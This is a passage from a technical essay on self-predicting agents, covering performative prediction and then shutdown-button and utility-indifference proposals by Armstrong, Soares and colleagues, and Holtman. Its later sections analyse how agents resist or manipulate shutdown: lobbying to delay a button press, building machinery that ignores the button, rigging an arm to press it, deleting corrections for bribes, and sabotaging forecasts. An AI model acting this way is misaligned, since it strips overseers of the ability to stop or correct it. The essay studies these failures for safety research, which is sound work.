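A real motor might not copy the prediction exactly. Suppose, for illustration, that when the robot gives probability *p* to the motor turning on, it turns on with probability 3*p*² − 2*p*³. The predictions 0, 1/2 and 1 all come true, but they differ in what happens when the robot starts from a nearby prediction. If the robot predicts 60%, the motor turns on about 65% of the time. If the robot corrects its prediction to 65%, the frequency rises to about 72%, and further corrections take it to 80%, 90% and 97%. A robot that starts at 40% moves towards 0 in the same way.

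Certainty that the motor will turn on and certainty that it won't are therefore both attractive fixed points, because correcting a nearby prediction moves it closer to certainty. A 50% prediction is a repulsive fixed point, because correcting a nearby prediction moves it further from 50%.

This motor's attractive points are the useful ones. But the designers could have connected it so that extreme predictions produced slightly less extreme frequencies, which would make 50% attractive and certainty either way repulsive. A robot that corrected its predictions from experience would then end up running its motor at random. Demski calls a motor "friendly" if its designers have made the useful predictions easy to learn.

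### Why the agent may never find the best prediction

So far, the robot has known how its motor responds. Demski wants it to be able to learn this, but doubts that it can in general. He assumes the robot has several hypotheses about the response, each with a weight, and that its *b* is their weighted average. After each outcome, the robot gives more weight to the hypotheses that were pushing its prediction towards what happened. For example, if the robot settled on 50% for an event, one hypothesis favored 33%, and the event didn't happen, that hypothesis gains weight.

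This method can fail even if one of the hypotheses is exactly right. Suppose the robot gives three quarters of the weight to the true formula and a quarter to a false hypothesis that the motor's chance of turning on is always half of what the robot predicts. The robot wants the motor on. If it predicted 100%, the true hypothesis would give 100% and the false one 50%, for a weighted average of 87.5%, so the prediction would fail the epistemic constraint. Every other prediction above zero fails too, so the robot has to predict that the motor will stay off. The motor then stays off, and because both hypotheses implied this, neither gains any weight. The robot can repeat this forever without discovering that it could have turned the motor on.

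If the true hypothesis had started with 90% of the weight, the robot could have settled on a prediction of about 94%. The motor would then have turned on about 99% of the time, whereas the false hypothesis implied about 47%, so the true hypothesis would have gained weight quickly. The robot can learn attractive points in this way, but only once it predicts something near them.

Demski compares the problem to a known weakness of decision markets, in which people bet on the outcome of each option an organization has, and the organization takes the option the bets favor. A trader who bets enough money that an option would be a disaster can stop the organization from taking it. The market then cancels the bet and returns the money, so the trader risks nothing. Demski thinks a kind of decision market designed by Caspar Oesterheld may be the best remedy, but he has no proposal for combining it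 with FixDT.

One reader replied that every agent leaves some possibilities untested. For example, nobody will ever find out whether doing a handstand under a full moon with a burning banknote between your toes would create utopia. Demski accepted the comparison. But a person who became curious about the handstand could try it, while the robot can't try predicting that its motor will turn on, because the epistemic constraint forbids predictions it believes to be false. The robot would have to break that constraint to learn that the prediction would have been true. The pessimistic Self-AIXI agent never walked to the room with the better reward either, but no rule prohibited it from doing so.

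The reader also suggested a way to find repulsive points. If the robot's beliefs imply that every prediction around some region gets pushed outwards, then by continuity there is a fixed point somewhere inside, and the robot can home in on it. Demski answered that the robot probably couldn't stay there. He pictures each hypothesis as a trader whose wealth is the hypothesis's weight. A trader who holds the price at an attractive point makes a profit, because small errors in its guess favor it. A trader who holds the price at a repulsive point makes nothing on average, so its wealth drifts up and down until it runs out.

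### Kosoy's reply

The researcher Vanessa Kosoy doesn't see what is so bad about settling for attractive fixed points. She sketches a version of FixDT for repeated choices, in which an agent learns which part of the world it controls. The agent watches two switches that each go up or down every round. One responds to the agent's predictions and the other behaves like a fair coin, but the agent doesn't know which is which.

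Suppose the responsive switch always goes up when the agent gives "up" more than a 60% chance. If the agent thinks each switch is equally likely to be the responsive one, it can predict a 75% chance of "up" for both, which is the average of 100% and 50%. This prediction is self-consistent given the agent's beliefs. The responsive switch then goes up every time and the other only half the time, so as soon as one goes down, the agent knows that switch is the coin and can control the other. Kosoy notes that if the response made the useful predictions repulsive, the agent would have only one self-consistent prediction and so no choice to make.

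Her sketch makes it plausible that a FixDT agent can learn what it controls if its initial hypotheses are reasonable. It doesn't resolve Demski's complaint that attractive fixed points can be terrible and repulsive ones wonderful. It also doesn't help the robot whose false hypothesis has enough weight to hide the good prediction, even though that prediction is attractive.

### Borrowing optimism from active inference

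Active inference, a theory that began in neuroscience, also treats actions as fulfilled predictions. In this theory, an agent moves its arm by predicting that the arm will move. The agent's predictions lean towards success, so fulfilling them tends to bring about what it wants. Demski considered whether this optimism could make good predictions easier for a FixDT agent to learn.

One way to steer the robot toward the better prediction is to change its motor. Suppose the robot wants the motor on, and designers make the motor turn on 10 percentage points more often than the robot predicts, up to a maximum of 100%. A prediction of 50% then leads to 60%, a prediction of 60% leads to 70%, and so on, so the only self-consistent prediction is 100%. The robot can no longer learn to keep the motor off, but it doesn't want to. Demski objects that the motor now needs information about which outcomes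 are better, so it is doing part of the deciding. Taken to its conclusion, the idea would have the motor calculate the best act from the robot's beliefs, which is ordinary decision theory.

The other way is to bias the predictions themselves. Demski imagines a television network that reports how many bank runs experts expect. Viewers react to the reports, so each week there are about 5% more runs than forecast. A forecast of 100 leads to 105 runs, and honestly correcting the forecast to 105 leads to about 110. A forecast of zero would come true, but it is repulsive. The executives therefore tell reporters to publish 10% less than the honest figure. Publishing 90 instead of 100 leads to about 95 runs, and the numbers then fall each week.

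Demski objects that the published figures are no longer anyone's best estimates, so there is little reason to treat them as probabilities. He also objects that viewers may notice the policy and correct for it. If they read 90 as 100, there are 105 runs again. The optimism therefore works only if the world responds to the number the agent adopts rather than to the number it would have adopted honestly. A robot's motor might respond to the adopted number, but a predictor who understood the robot could respond to the honest one.

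### Following the corrections wherever they lead

An agent that can't compare all its self-consistent predictions can still correct its current prediction. Organizations do something similar when they retrain a statistical model on data that the model's use has changed. For example, a bank that thinks a borrower is likely to default may charge her more interest, which makes her more likely to default. *Performative Prediction* (Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues, 2020) describes this situation in general terms, and a large literature has followed.

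A model is performatively stable if no other model would have a lower average error on the data it produces. Retraining a stable model on its own data gives back the same model. A model is performatively optimal if it has the lowest average error when each model is judged on the data it would itself produce. The stable model corresponds to an equilibrium choice and the optimal one to the commitment optimum. *On the Computational Complexity of Performative Prediction* (Anagnostides, Chauhan and colleagues, 2026) similarly compares stable models to a Nash equilibrium and optimal models to a Stackelberg equilibrium, in which one player commits to a move before the others respond.

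Perdomo and colleagues illustrate the difference with a biased coin. In a simplified version, the coin lands heads 60% of the time if the forecast is 50%, and each percentage point the forecast rises above 50% increases the chance of heads by a quarter of a point. The forecaster's penalty is again the squared gap between the forecast and the result.

| | Forecast of heads | Actual chance of heads | Expected penalty |
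|---|---|---|---|
| Stable | 63.3% | 63.3% | 0.232 |
| Optimal | 70% | 65% | 0.230 |

The optimal forecast is wrong by five points, but it makes the coin more predictable, which more than offsets the error. A forecaster who kept correcting her forecast would go from 60% to 62.5%, then to 63.1%, and converge on the stable value.

Perdomo and colleagues proved that retraining always converges in this way if a quantity called ρ is below 1. ρ is high when the data are sensitive to the model and the model's errors are sensitive to the data, and low when the error rises steeply as the model moves away from its best fit. Each round of retraining multiplies the distance between any two models by at most ρ, so every starting model converges to the same final model. This is reassuring for the bank, but it doesn't help an agent choose among several self-predictions, because when ρ is below 1 only one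 would come true.

When predictions have stronger effects, the prediction that retraining leads to may depend on the agent's first guess, as it does in the agreeing case. If so, the first guess, rather than retraining itself, determines which prediction the agent adopts.

### What researchers have proved about stable models

Anagnostides and colleagues proved that if ρ is even slightly above 1, finding an approximately stable model is in general as hard as finding a Nash equilibrium in an arbitrary game, which probably can't be done efficiently. This is true even when the error is squared distance and the data shift in proportion to the model. They also showed that any method that works by retraining, however it picks the next model, may need a number of rounds that grows exponentially with the size of the problem.

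If the data jump as the model changes, there may be no stable model. *The Stability of Online Algorithms in Performative Prediction* (Farina and Perdomo, 2026) gives an example from the 2020 work in which the outcome is 0 if the forecast is above 1/2 and 1 otherwise. A forecaster who always predicts the last outcome alternates between 0 and 1 forever. Such jumps are common in practice. For example, schools in Wisconsin give extra help to students whose predicted chance of graduating is below a cutoff, and the actual chance of graduating jumps at that cutoff.

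Farina and Perdomo avoid both problems by letting the forecaster choose at random among many models. Their method uses a no-regret algorithm, which means that over many rounds its average error becomes at most negligibly higher than that of the best single model in hindsight. They proved that if a forecaster runs such an algorithm and then picks at random from all the models it used, the resulting mixture is approximately stable, however people respond to the predictions.

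In the alternating example, the forecasts converge if the agent predicts the average of all past outcomes instead of the last one. Starting from 0, they are 0, 1, 1/2, 2/3, 1/2, 3/5, 1/2, 4/7 and so on, approaching 1/2. The outcomes still alternate between 0 and 1, and no fixed forecast would have had a lower average error on them than a forecast of 1/2.

This is a weaker kind of consistency than a self-prediction needs. Each forecast near 1/2 leads to an outcome of exactly 0 or exactly 1, so each is off by about 1/2. The mixture is stable only because these errors cancel on average. An agent that used it to predict its own acts would be well calibrated over many decisions even though each prediction was far off.

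The no-regret method can require a great many models, but an organization that can collect data every day may be able to replace its model only a few dozen times a year. A later paper, *Stabilizing Performative Feedback Loops with Minimal Model Deployments* (Farina and Perdomo, 2026), describes a faster method, which needs roughly *d* · log(1/ε) models when each model has *d* adjustable numbers and the permitted error is ε. Each additional digit of accuracy therefore requires about the same number of further models. Farina and Perdomo also show that when ρ is at most 1, and the usual conditions on the error and the data hold, the forecaster can replace the mixture this method finds with a single stable model by averaging the models in it.

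### Stable predictions can be the worst ones

None of these methods is designed to find a good stable prediction. *Revisiting the Predictability of Performative, Social Events* gives an example in which an event's actual probability is one point higher than the forecast if the forecast is 50% or less, and one point lower otherwise. A forecaster who announces 0 is wrong by one point, and her expected squared penalty is only 0.01. If she keeps correcting her forecast, it rises by a point each round and reaches 50% after 50 rounds. She can then be almost perfectly calibrated by randomly mixing 50% and very slightly more, but her expected penalty is about 0.25, which is as high as any forecast could give her. The only prediction that repeated correction leads to is also the worst, which is what Demski feared for FixDT.

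*Dissecting Performative Prediction* (2026), a survey of the field, describes stability mainly as a stand-in for optimality, which is what the person using a model usually wants. The survey adds that stability is easier to certify and that the main methods for reaching it need only retraining. Perdomo and colleagues proved that every stable model is close to every optimal one if the error has a steep enough minimum and predictions affect the data smoothly, so the substitution is reasonable under those conditions. Outside them, it is still unclear when stable predictions are also optimal, and Farina and Perdomo list this as an important open problem.

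### Reporting a range instead of choosing

Choosing the best prediction also assumes that we trust whoever does the choosing. Heitzig is concerned with an AI system that only answers questions, which its designers hope will have no goals of its own. If several answers would come true, the system's rule for picking one gives it some control over what happens. Scoring the system for accuracy doesn't make it indifferent between those answers. *Incentivizing honest performative predictions with proper scoring rules* (2023) proves that even when every prediction would fulfil itself, a standard accuracy score is higher for some than for others. With the squared penalty, for example, a self-fulfilling forecast of 50% gets a penalty of 0.25 and a self-fulfilling forecast of 0 or 100% gets none, so the system would have a reason to make the world more predictable.

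In June 2026, Heitzig proposed removing the choice. His example is a founder who asks how likely her startup is to succeed. Her investors will also read the answer, which will affect how much money they provide and how hard everyone works. If the system announces 10%, her chance is 10%, and the same holds for 80% and 90%. The fixed point at 80% is repulsive, so a slightly different announcement would lead away from it. All three numbers would be honest answers, and her question doesn't determine which one the system should give.

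An estimate of how likely success would be if nobody read the estimate can become wrong once someone reads it. In Heitzig's worked version of the example, the founder's chance of success is 40% if nobody reads the answer, but it falls to about 31% once she reads "40%".

He therefore has the system report a set of probabilities. A natural requirement, that the founder's actual chance after the announcement be in the set, is too weak. The set containing only 10% and the set containing only 90% both meet it, so the system still has a choice. The range from 0 to 100% also meets it, whatever the facts are.

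His stronger requirement allows for the fact that the founder may narrow the answer down. Told "between 10% and 40%", she might decide to believe 10%, or 30% to 40%, and act on that. For any set *C*, let *f(C)* be her chance of success if she acts on *C*. A set is strongly self-consistent if

*C = { f(C′) : C′ is part of C }*.

This means that her actual chance is in the set however she narrows the answer, and that every value in the set would result from some way of narrowing it. The empty set is a subset of every set, and Heitzig interprets it as the system giving no answer. Every strongly self-consistent set therefore contains the 40% baseline.

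The Knaster–Tarski theorem guarantees that such a set exists and that one of them is contained in all the others. It applies to a rule that takes a set and returns all the chances that could result from acting on its parts, provided that enlarging the set never removes a result. The rule meets this condition because a larger set keeps all the parts of a smaller one. This holds however the founder responds, even if she does the opposite of what she reads. The theorem therefore applies to every case, whereas for a single number it applied only to agreeing cases and could leave several answers. Heitzig would have the system report the smallest set.

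The system can build this set from scratch, starting with the baseline of 40%. Acting on "40%" gives about 31%, so it adds 31%. Acting on "31% or 40%" gives about 27%, so it adds 27%, and continues in the same way. In Heitzig's example, the resulting set contains everything from 10% to about 26%, plus scattered values up to 40%. If the question isn't performative, so that *f* is the same for every set, the process stops immediately with the ordinary single answer.

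### What the range costs

The founder's set leaves out 80% and 90%, although announcing either number would have made it true. Her baseline of 40% is below the repulsive point at 80%, so the process moves down to 10% and never reaches the better outcomes. Heitzig also defines an even-handed version, which is the smallest strongly self-consistent set that includes the baseline and every single-number prediction that would come true. This set runs from 10% to 90%. If the founder acts on that whole range, her chance is about 41%, almost the same as if she had never asked.

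He also considers allowing only unbroken ranges. If higher announcements never lower the founder's chance, and she never reacts to a range more extremely than to the values in it, the smallest answer is the range between the baseline and the fixed point that repeated corrections would reach, which here is 10% to 40%. This range is easy to compute and read, but it can depend heavily on the baseline. A baseline of 79% would give 10% to 79%, while a baseline of 81% would give 81% to 90%.

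The system has nothing left to choose in any of these versions, but its designers must still decide what kinds of set to allow and whether to use the smallest set or the even-handed one. Heitzig leaves open which of those two is better. The designers also need to know how the founder would respond to every set the system might announce, although it will announce only one. Heitzig lists this as an open question too, and it is similar to the difficulty Demski's robot has with its motor.

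When an event works against its forecast, the set may give almost no information about it. Suppose an event has a 50% chance if there is no forecast, and otherwise happens exactly when the forecast is below 50%. The set must contain 50%. It must also contain 0%, the event's chance after a forecast of 50%, and therefore 100%, its chance after a forecast of 0%. This set describes the situation fairly, but it is no use for planning.

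A wide range can still support caution. Heitzig relates his proposal to Scientist AI, a program led by Yoshua Bengio to build systems that predict without pursuing goals. There, a separate component decides which of the predictor's outputs to release. It could withhold an output, or refer it to a person, whenever the highest probability of harm in the set exceeded some limit. But Heitzig notes that this component releases a single output, while his method gives it a set.

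An agent that must act on a forecast of itself has the same difficulty. Suppose an agent in the agreeing case receives the full range of self-predictions, from certainty of *B* to certainty of *A*. *A* is then worth anything from 0 to 2, and *B* anything from 0 to 1. Comparing worst cases favors neither act, since both could be worth nothing. Comparing best cases favors *A*, but that amounts to choosing the best prediction.

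## Where do shutdown proposals rely on the agent's forecast of its own conduct?

An agent with a shutdown button has a simpler forecasting task than Demski's robot, because it has to predict only its later choices, not its current one. These forecasts are still enough to make an ordinary agent resist the button. The first proposals for removing that resistance used the same forecasts to calculate how much to compensate the agent if the button is pressed.

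### Why an accurate forecast leads to resistance

*Self-Modification of Policy and Utility Function in Rational Agents* (Everitt, Filan and colleagues, 2016) compares three designs for agents that can rewrite their own goals. Such an agent needs to predict how it will act after the change, and its designers have to decide whether to evaluate the results by its current goals or its modified ones.

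| Design | Whose conduct it predicts | Whose goals judge the results | What it does |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hedonistic | Present or altered self's | Altered self's | Gives itself goals that anything satisfies |
| Ignorant | Present self's | Present self's | Doesn't care whether it rewrites itself |
| Realistic | Altered self's | Present self's | Avoids harmful rewrites, but resists correction |

One example is a program that plays chess for reward and finds a bug that lets it replace its goal with one that every outcome fully satisfies. The hedonistic agent replaces its goal because it will then rate every outcome as perfect. The ignorant agent assumes it will keep playing good chess however it changes itself, so it might rewrite itself by accident. The realistic agent predicts its altered self would have no reason to win, so it keeps its original goal.

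Everitt and colleagues proved that if a realistic agent starts with the best policy, any policy it later adopts will serve its original goals equally well. A designer wants this if the original goals are right. But if they are wrong, the agent can foresee that a corrected version of itself would pursue different goals, and Everitt and colleagues note that it will resist the correction.

A theorem by the philosopher Elliott Thornley assumes that the agent plans by backward induction, which means it predicts its own later choices and uses those predictions to choose what to do now. *Revisiting the shutdown problem* (Thorstad, 2026) restates the theorem for an agent that can leave a shutdown button alone, make a press less likely or make one more likely. The other premises are mostly standard assumptions about preferences, along with the assumption that the agent doesn't mind tampering with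 the button as such. The theorem concludes that the agent reliably prevents a press if it prefers what it expects to get without one, and reliably causes a press if it prefers what it expects to get after one.

Thorstad points out that preferences can depend on a request, without challenging the premise about backward induction. His dog prefers to eat whatever it picks up on a walk, but drops it when he asks. A designer can similarly make an agent want to shut down once someone presses the button. That isn't enough by itself, because the agent may still prefer beforehand that nobody presses it.

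An agent that judges its later conduct by its present values may avoid learning what it ought to value. *Motivated Value Selection for Artificial Agents* (Armstrong, 2015) describes an agent that gives a 50% chance each to cakes and deaths being what it ought to value. It can bake one cake or cause three deaths, and it can first ask which is right. By its present values, each cake or death is worth half a unit. If it doesn't ask, it causes three deaths, worth 1.5. If it asks, it expects to bake one cake or cause three deaths with equal probability, worth 1 on average, so it doesn't ask.

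If the agent used the values it would have after hearing the answer, asking would be worth 2, and it would ask. But if it has already worked out that the answer will be "cake", asking is worth only 1, while staying ignorant is still worth 1.5. Armstrong concludes that the agent must not be able to steer its expected values in any direction, even conditional on some further fact. He didn't know how to build an agent that meets this condition, so he turned to compensation.

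### Paying the agent for the change

*Proper value learning through indifference* explains compensation with an offer to turn Gandhi into a mass murderer. His price should equal the difference, judged by his current values, between what he would do as himself and what he would do as a murderer. At that price, he neither gains nor loses by accepting.

This method, utility indifference, dates from a short report, Armstrong (2010), *Utility indifference*, in which a guard is ready to blow up an AI at the first hint of betrayal. A capable AI would simply seize the detonator first. Armstrong's remedy is to let a random event, such as a quantum measurement, decide whether the explosives go off, and to make the AI indifferent to the result. For each history leading up to the event, let *U(E₁)* be the AI's average utility if the explosion happens and *U(E₀)* its average utility if it doesn't. In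 worlds with an explosion, its original utility *u* becomes

*u − U(E₁) + U(E₀)*.

The average is now the same either way, so the AI gains nothing by changing the odds. Nobody has to understand *u* to make this adjustment. But *U(E₀)* depends on what the AI would do if it survived, so the AI's utility now contains a forecast of its own conduct.

### The 2015 model and its circle

The three-step model of Soares and colleagues shows this more clearly. The agent takes a first action, *a₁*, the programmers press the button or leave it alone, and the agent then takes a second action, *a₂*. The programmers have written two utility functions. *U_N* is their first, possibly mistaken, attempt to describe the agent's normal work, and *U_S* rewards shutting down.

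A simple combination would use *U_N* without a press and *U_S* after one. Soares and colleagues proved that the agent will then accept a cost to prevent or cause a press if the reward for shutting down is badly set. A reward that starts out right also goes wrong when the agent's prospects change, for example if it wins a lottery. They therefore add a correction, *f(a₁)*, to *U_S* after a press:

*f(a₁) = E[U_N | no press; a₁] − E[U_S | press; a₁]*.

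Here *E* means the average value the agent expects. If it expects 10 from continuing to work and 3 from shutting down, the correction adds 7 to shutting down, so it expects 10 either way.

To calculate those averages, the agent has to predict its second action. It will choose whichever action maximises its utility, and after a press its utility includes *f*. So *f* depends on the second action, which itself depends on *f*.

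Soares and colleagues point out that this circularity is harmless because *f(a₁)* does not vary with *a₂*. Suppose that after a press *U_S* gives 3 for shutting down and 0 for continuing. If *f(a₁)* is 7, the totals are 10 and 7, so shutting down is still better by 3. The agent can therefore work out its second action from *U_S* alone, use that to calculate *f*, and then choose its first action.

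Here the self-prediction *q* changes the utility *u(a, q)* of every act *a* by the same amount, so it can never change which act is best. In the agreeing and opposing cases, it changed the utilities of the two acts by different amounts.

The argument assumes that the agent holds the forecast fixed when it chooses its second action. Soares and colleagues don't discuss an agent that lets the forecast vary with the act, but their formula implies that such an agent would have no reason to shut down. Shutting down would be worth 3 + (10 − 3) and carrying on would be worth 0 + (10 − 0), which both equal 10. An agent following functional decision theory might well let the forecast vary in this way, since the forecast and the act could both depend on the output of the same decision function. The equilibrium choice here is to shut down, while every second action ties for the commitment optimum.

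Armstrong and O'Rourke (2017), in *'Indifference' methods for managing agent rewards*, explicitly include the agent's own policy in the correction and notice a related weakness. The correction cancels whatever the agent expects to earn after the change, so an agent that deleted the correction would neither gain nor lose. They suggest subtracting slightly less than the full amount. If the agent subtracts 99% of what it expects to get from *U_S*, an agent that lets the forecast vary gets 10.03 for shutting down and 10 for carrying on, so it shuts down. However, the agent then has a slight reason to cause a press, because a press is worth 0.03 more than no press.

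### More than one chance to press

With many time steps, the agent needs a separate correction for every history after which someone might press the button. Soares and colleagues mention this in a footnote and set it aside. Armstrong and O'Rourke proved that the method works over many steps if the change comes at one known time. The agent follows its old reward function until then and the new one afterwards.

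The argument also extends to a press at any of several times, provided that a press is permanent and the agent applies the correction when it happens. Suppose there are two chances to press. At the second, the agent expects 10 from working on and 3 from shutting down, so the correction is 7 and the agent expects 10 whether or not the press happens. Continuing past the first chance is therefore worth 10. If shutting down at the first chance is worth 4, the correction there is 6. Each correction uses only numbers that the agent has already calculated, as in ordinary backward induction.

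If people can reverse a press, however, the agent's best act after a press depends on what it would do once they restored its old goal, and its best act under the old goal depends on what it would do after another press. The agent can still work backward from the last step, but only if there is one. Hudson (2025), in *Corrigibility Transformation*, defines the best policies for agents with changeable goals when there is no last step, and says that optimality is then "defined within an equilibrium of policies". There could be several such equilibria.

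The circularity can also return if people react to the forecast. A reaction that only changes the chance of a press does no harm, because the corrected agent doesn't care about that chance. But suppose the agent has two ways to shut down, and the staff prepare for the one they predict. If *U_S* takes its values from the agreeing case, the first way is worth 2 when everyone expects it, and the second is worth 1 when everyone expects that one. With 10 available from continuing to work, the correction should be 8 or 9, depending on which forecast comes true. If whoever calculates the correction expects the first way and the agent expects to use the second, the agent expects only 1 + 8 = 9 from a press and has a reason to prevent it. In an opposing case, an agent that can't randomize would have no correct forecast.

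Armstrong also acknowledges in both papers that people could penalize an agent for having particular goals, rather than for its acts. In the 2010 report, he imagines someone who has sworn to blow up any AI that is indifferent in this way, which would give the AI a reason to stop being indifferent.

If the button is certain to be pressed, the agent cannot calculate *E[U_N | no press; a₁]*, because averaging over an event with zero probability means dividing zero by zero. Armstrong warned about this in 2010 and recommended using a quantum measurement, partly because no one could become certain of its result. The same problem arises if a perfect predictor always presses the button when it expects a particular first action.

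### Why the agent will not keep its successors stoppable

Even when the forecasts are accurate, the correction can make the agent behave badly. Soares and colleagues imagine an agent that is about to write software to control heavy machinery on a building site. It could make the machinery stop when someone presses the button, but the work would suffer slightly.

| | Machinery obeys the button | Machinery ignores the button |
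|---|---|---|
| Expected *U_N* without a press | 9 | 10 |
| Expected *U_S* after a press | 3 | −997 |
| Correction after a press | 6 | 1,007 |
| Total, with or without a press | 9 | 10 |

The agent chooses machinery that ignores the button. Such machinery would be disastrous by *U_S*, but the correction cancels the whole loss. More generally, the agent prefers the action that is better by *U_N*, however small the advantage and however much worse the action is by *U_S* (Theorem 6 in the 2015 paper), so it will not give up any *U_N* to make sure that the systems it builds can be stopped.

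Yudkowsky and Fallenstein traced this failure to the minus sign in the correction. The agent subtracts the value it expects from shutting down, so it gets more compensation if it expects the shutdown to go badly. Dropping that term would not solve the problem, because the agent would then try to get its button pressed. In the original example, a press would be worth 3 + 10, compared with 10 without one.

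Soares and colleagues think this problem is fairly central to the method. They wanted the agent to do its normal work exactly as a *U_N* maximiser would until someone presses the button, but a *U_N* maximiser would choose the unstoppable machinery. This conflicts with their requirement that the agent keep its successors stoppable, and they leave open how much it should be willing to sacrifice to do so.

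### The coin and the arm

The other failure comes from the "no press" condition in the formula. Because the correction makes the agent's prospects equal in both cases, the agent rates each first action by *E[U_N | no press; a₁]*, which means it plans as though nobody will press the button.

Suppose a fair coin gives the agent 10 units of *U_N* if it lands heads and nothing if it lands tails. If the agent just watches, it expects 5. It could instead build an arm that presses the button whenever the coin lands tails. The button would then stay unpressed only on heads, so *E[U_N | no press]* would be 10. On tails, the arm would press the button and the correction would raise the agent's expected utility to 10. The agent therefore builds the arm, even though the coin still lands tails half the time.

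The agent would remove an arm that pressed the button when a coin landed heads. If the agent couldn't reach the button, it might commit to doing something destructive after every disappointment, so that the programmers would shut it down. Soares and colleagues also worry that if people would shut the agent down when they heard what it considers good news, it would try to change those people.

They compare this with evidential decision theory, which the philosopher David Lewis accused of recommending "an irrational policy of managing the news". The agent can't influence the coin, but it can arrange for an unpressed button to be a sign of heads, and the formula rewards it for that. The comparison isn't exact. An evidential theorist who simply wanted *U_N* would see no point in building the arm, because building it isn't evidence that the coin will land heads. The arm and an unpressed button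 together are evidence of heads, but the agent assumes the button is unpressed only because of the correction.

Soares and colleagues suggest that the agent might ask what would have happened without a press, rather than what it would infer from the absence of one. The result then depends on when the comparison starts. If it starts before the toss, continuing to work would have been worth 5. The agent gets 10 on heads and a compensated 5 on tails, an average of 7.5, so the arm is still worth building. If it starts after the coin has landed tails, continuing to work would have been worth nothing, so the compensation brings the agent only to zero on tails. The average is then 5, and the agent gains nothing from the arm.

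Armstrong's 2010 formula already has this feature because it compares only worlds with the same history up to the random event. If an arm set off the event on tails, the agent would have tails whatever the event's outcome.

### Armstrong's later versions

In the 2015 paper on value selection, the shutdown signal travels along a wire, where a random event almost always lets it through but has a tiny chance of blocking it. The agent values the worlds where the signal gets through as if the signal had been blocked, so it has no reason to protect itself from the signal, although it knows that the signal will almost certainly work. Armstrong considers this safer than giving a very capable system the false belief that nobody will ever press the button.

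He then extends the idea from shutdown to any change of goals. When a signal changes the agent's utility function from *u* to *v*, its new utility is

*v − E(v | change) + E(u | no change)*,

plus a constant left over from earlier changes. He proves that the agent acts purely on *u* before the change and purely on *v* after it, and gains nothing by blocking or encouraging it. He concedes that the agent will give up any amount of what it will value later for a tiny gain now, because indifference requires that. An indifferent agent might also take the shutdown equipment apart if it needs the materials, so Armstrong says designers must combine indifference with more active measures.

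Armstrong and O'Rourke later describe two methods that don't need a forecast of what the agent will actually do. In their example, a robot at a concert hands out wristbands to adults at the door and later sells drinks to anyone wearing one. If it earns rewards for both jobs, it gives everybody a wristband, because this earns it an expected 0.99 per visitor, compared with about 0.50 if it judges ages as well as it can.

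One remedy, the policy counterfactual, rewards the robot for serving people who would have had a wristband if it had followed a fixed default policy of checking everyone's ID. Whether a visitor would have passed that check depends on the visitor's age, which the robot can't change. The objective isn't circular, because the robot uses a policy that someone else specified instead of a forecast of its own conduct. But this doesn't suit a shutdown button, because the agent would respond to what people would have done in an imaginary history instead of what they do now.

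The other remedy, the causal counterfactual, ties the reward to events that the robot can't influence or distinguish from the ones the designers care about. At the concert, a person checks the ID of one visitor in a hundred at random. The robot is rewarded for serving an adult and penalized for serving a minor only if that visitor's ID is checked. Since it usually doesn't know whose ID is checked, it has to treat everyone properly. The method depends on finding such events, and there may not be any for a shutdown button.

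### Holtman's construction

*Corrigibility with Utility Preservation* (Holtman 2020, first released in 2019) gives the most developed version of the correction. It tests the correction in a simulated car factory run by an agent that can predict its world perfectly. The agent can build ten cars in each step. A petrol car earns 2 until people press a button to end petrol production, and −2 afterwards, while an electric car always earns 1. Without lobbying, people press the button after the sixth step. The agent can also build only nine petrol cars in a step and use the spare capacity to lobby people to press the button earlier or later.

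Without a correction, the agent lobbied to delay the button press. When one round of lobbying could postpone the press by five steps, it lobbied once every five steps, and the people never pressed the button during the factory's 25-step life. Holtman could stop the lobbying by raising the reward for electric cars after the press to exactly 2, but at 2.5 the agent lobbied for an earlier press.

The correction he settled on is

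*f = V_N − V_S*,

which the agent calculates when someone presses the button. *V_N* is what an agent with only the normal rewards would achieve from that moment on, by those rewards. *V_S* is what an agent with only the post-press rewards would achieve, by its own. With this correction, the agent built petrol cars for six steps and then switched to electric ones, without lobbying, however effective lobbying would have been.

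Both terms are forecasts of hypothetical agents with simpler goals, so the actual agent's utility no longer refers to its own choices. The calculation starts from the world at the moment of the press, so the agent doesn't have to imagine that an inevitable press fails to happen. Holtman had run into this problem when he simulated a version of the 2015 correction. The agent knew exactly when people would press the button, which left part of the formula undefined. When he had the simulator fill in a zero for that part, the agent resumed lobbying.

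Holtman also simulated a version of the coin-and-arm example in which the agent can gamble on producing twenty cars or none, and the arm presses the button if the agent loses. With the 2015 correction, the agent gambled even when its chance of winning was only 30%, whereas with Holtman's correction it gambled only when the chance was at least 50%, and the arm did not affect its choice. The agent is still indifferent to using an arm that takes no resources, so Holtman relies on designers to make pressing or disabling the button use a lot of them.

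Using hypothetical forecasts also gives the agent a reason to protect its own shutdown goals. Suppose continuing to work is worth 10 and an intact agent would get 3 after the shutdown button is pressed, so the correction is 7. An agent that has damaged its shutdown goals might get only 1 after a press. The correction would still be 7, because it is based on what an intact agent would get, so the damaged agent's total would be 8 instead of 10. Holtman argues that the 2015 model didn't capture this incentive partly because it placed the agent's utility function outside the world, where nothing could damage it.

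Damage to the rest of the world, however, lowers the hypothetical forecast as well as the actual result, so the agent may have no reason to prevent it. In one simulation, the agent wouldn't give up a single car to save the equipment it needed to build electric cars after the press. In another, it was indifferent to whether a second assembly line could be stopped. Holtman therefore adds a large penalty whenever an agent with only the post-press rewards couldn't achieve some minimum. This fixed both cases, but it doesn't fix every similar one. For example, the penalty gives the agent no reason to ensure that a line building only petrol engines can be stopped, because the rewards count only finished cars.

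The agent also keeps investing as if the press will never come. In one run, just before the press, it stopped production to improve a petrol line that it then never used.

### What Holtman has to assume

Holtman proves that, both before and after a press, the agent acts as the relevant simpler agent would. The proof needs three assumptions:

- The agent can always find a best action that leaves its reward function intact.
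- A reward function gives the same score whichever of the three agents is using it.
- The rest of the world responds in the same way to all three.

The first assumption fails in a hostile world. In one simulation, a creature offers the agent free petrol cars if it will delete its correction. The agent refuses four cars but accepts six. A heavy penalty for altering its reward function raises the bribe needed to about 5,000 cars, but it also makes the agent easier to blackmail. With the penalty, the agent would hand over two cars to anyone who threatened to alter that function, even if the threat was not very believable.

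When the third assumption fails, the agent can gain reward by manipulating the forecast. It could build a device that reads the agent's reward function and sabotages electric car production if the function contains only the post-press rewards. The actual agent's reward function also contains the normal rewards and the correction, so the device never goes off in reality, but it does go off in the forecast for *V_S*. If that forecast falls from 3 to 0, the correction rises from 7 to 10, and the agent expects 13 from a press instead of 10. Holtman calls this virtual self-sabotage. In his simulations, the agent built the device and then lobbied for an earlier press.

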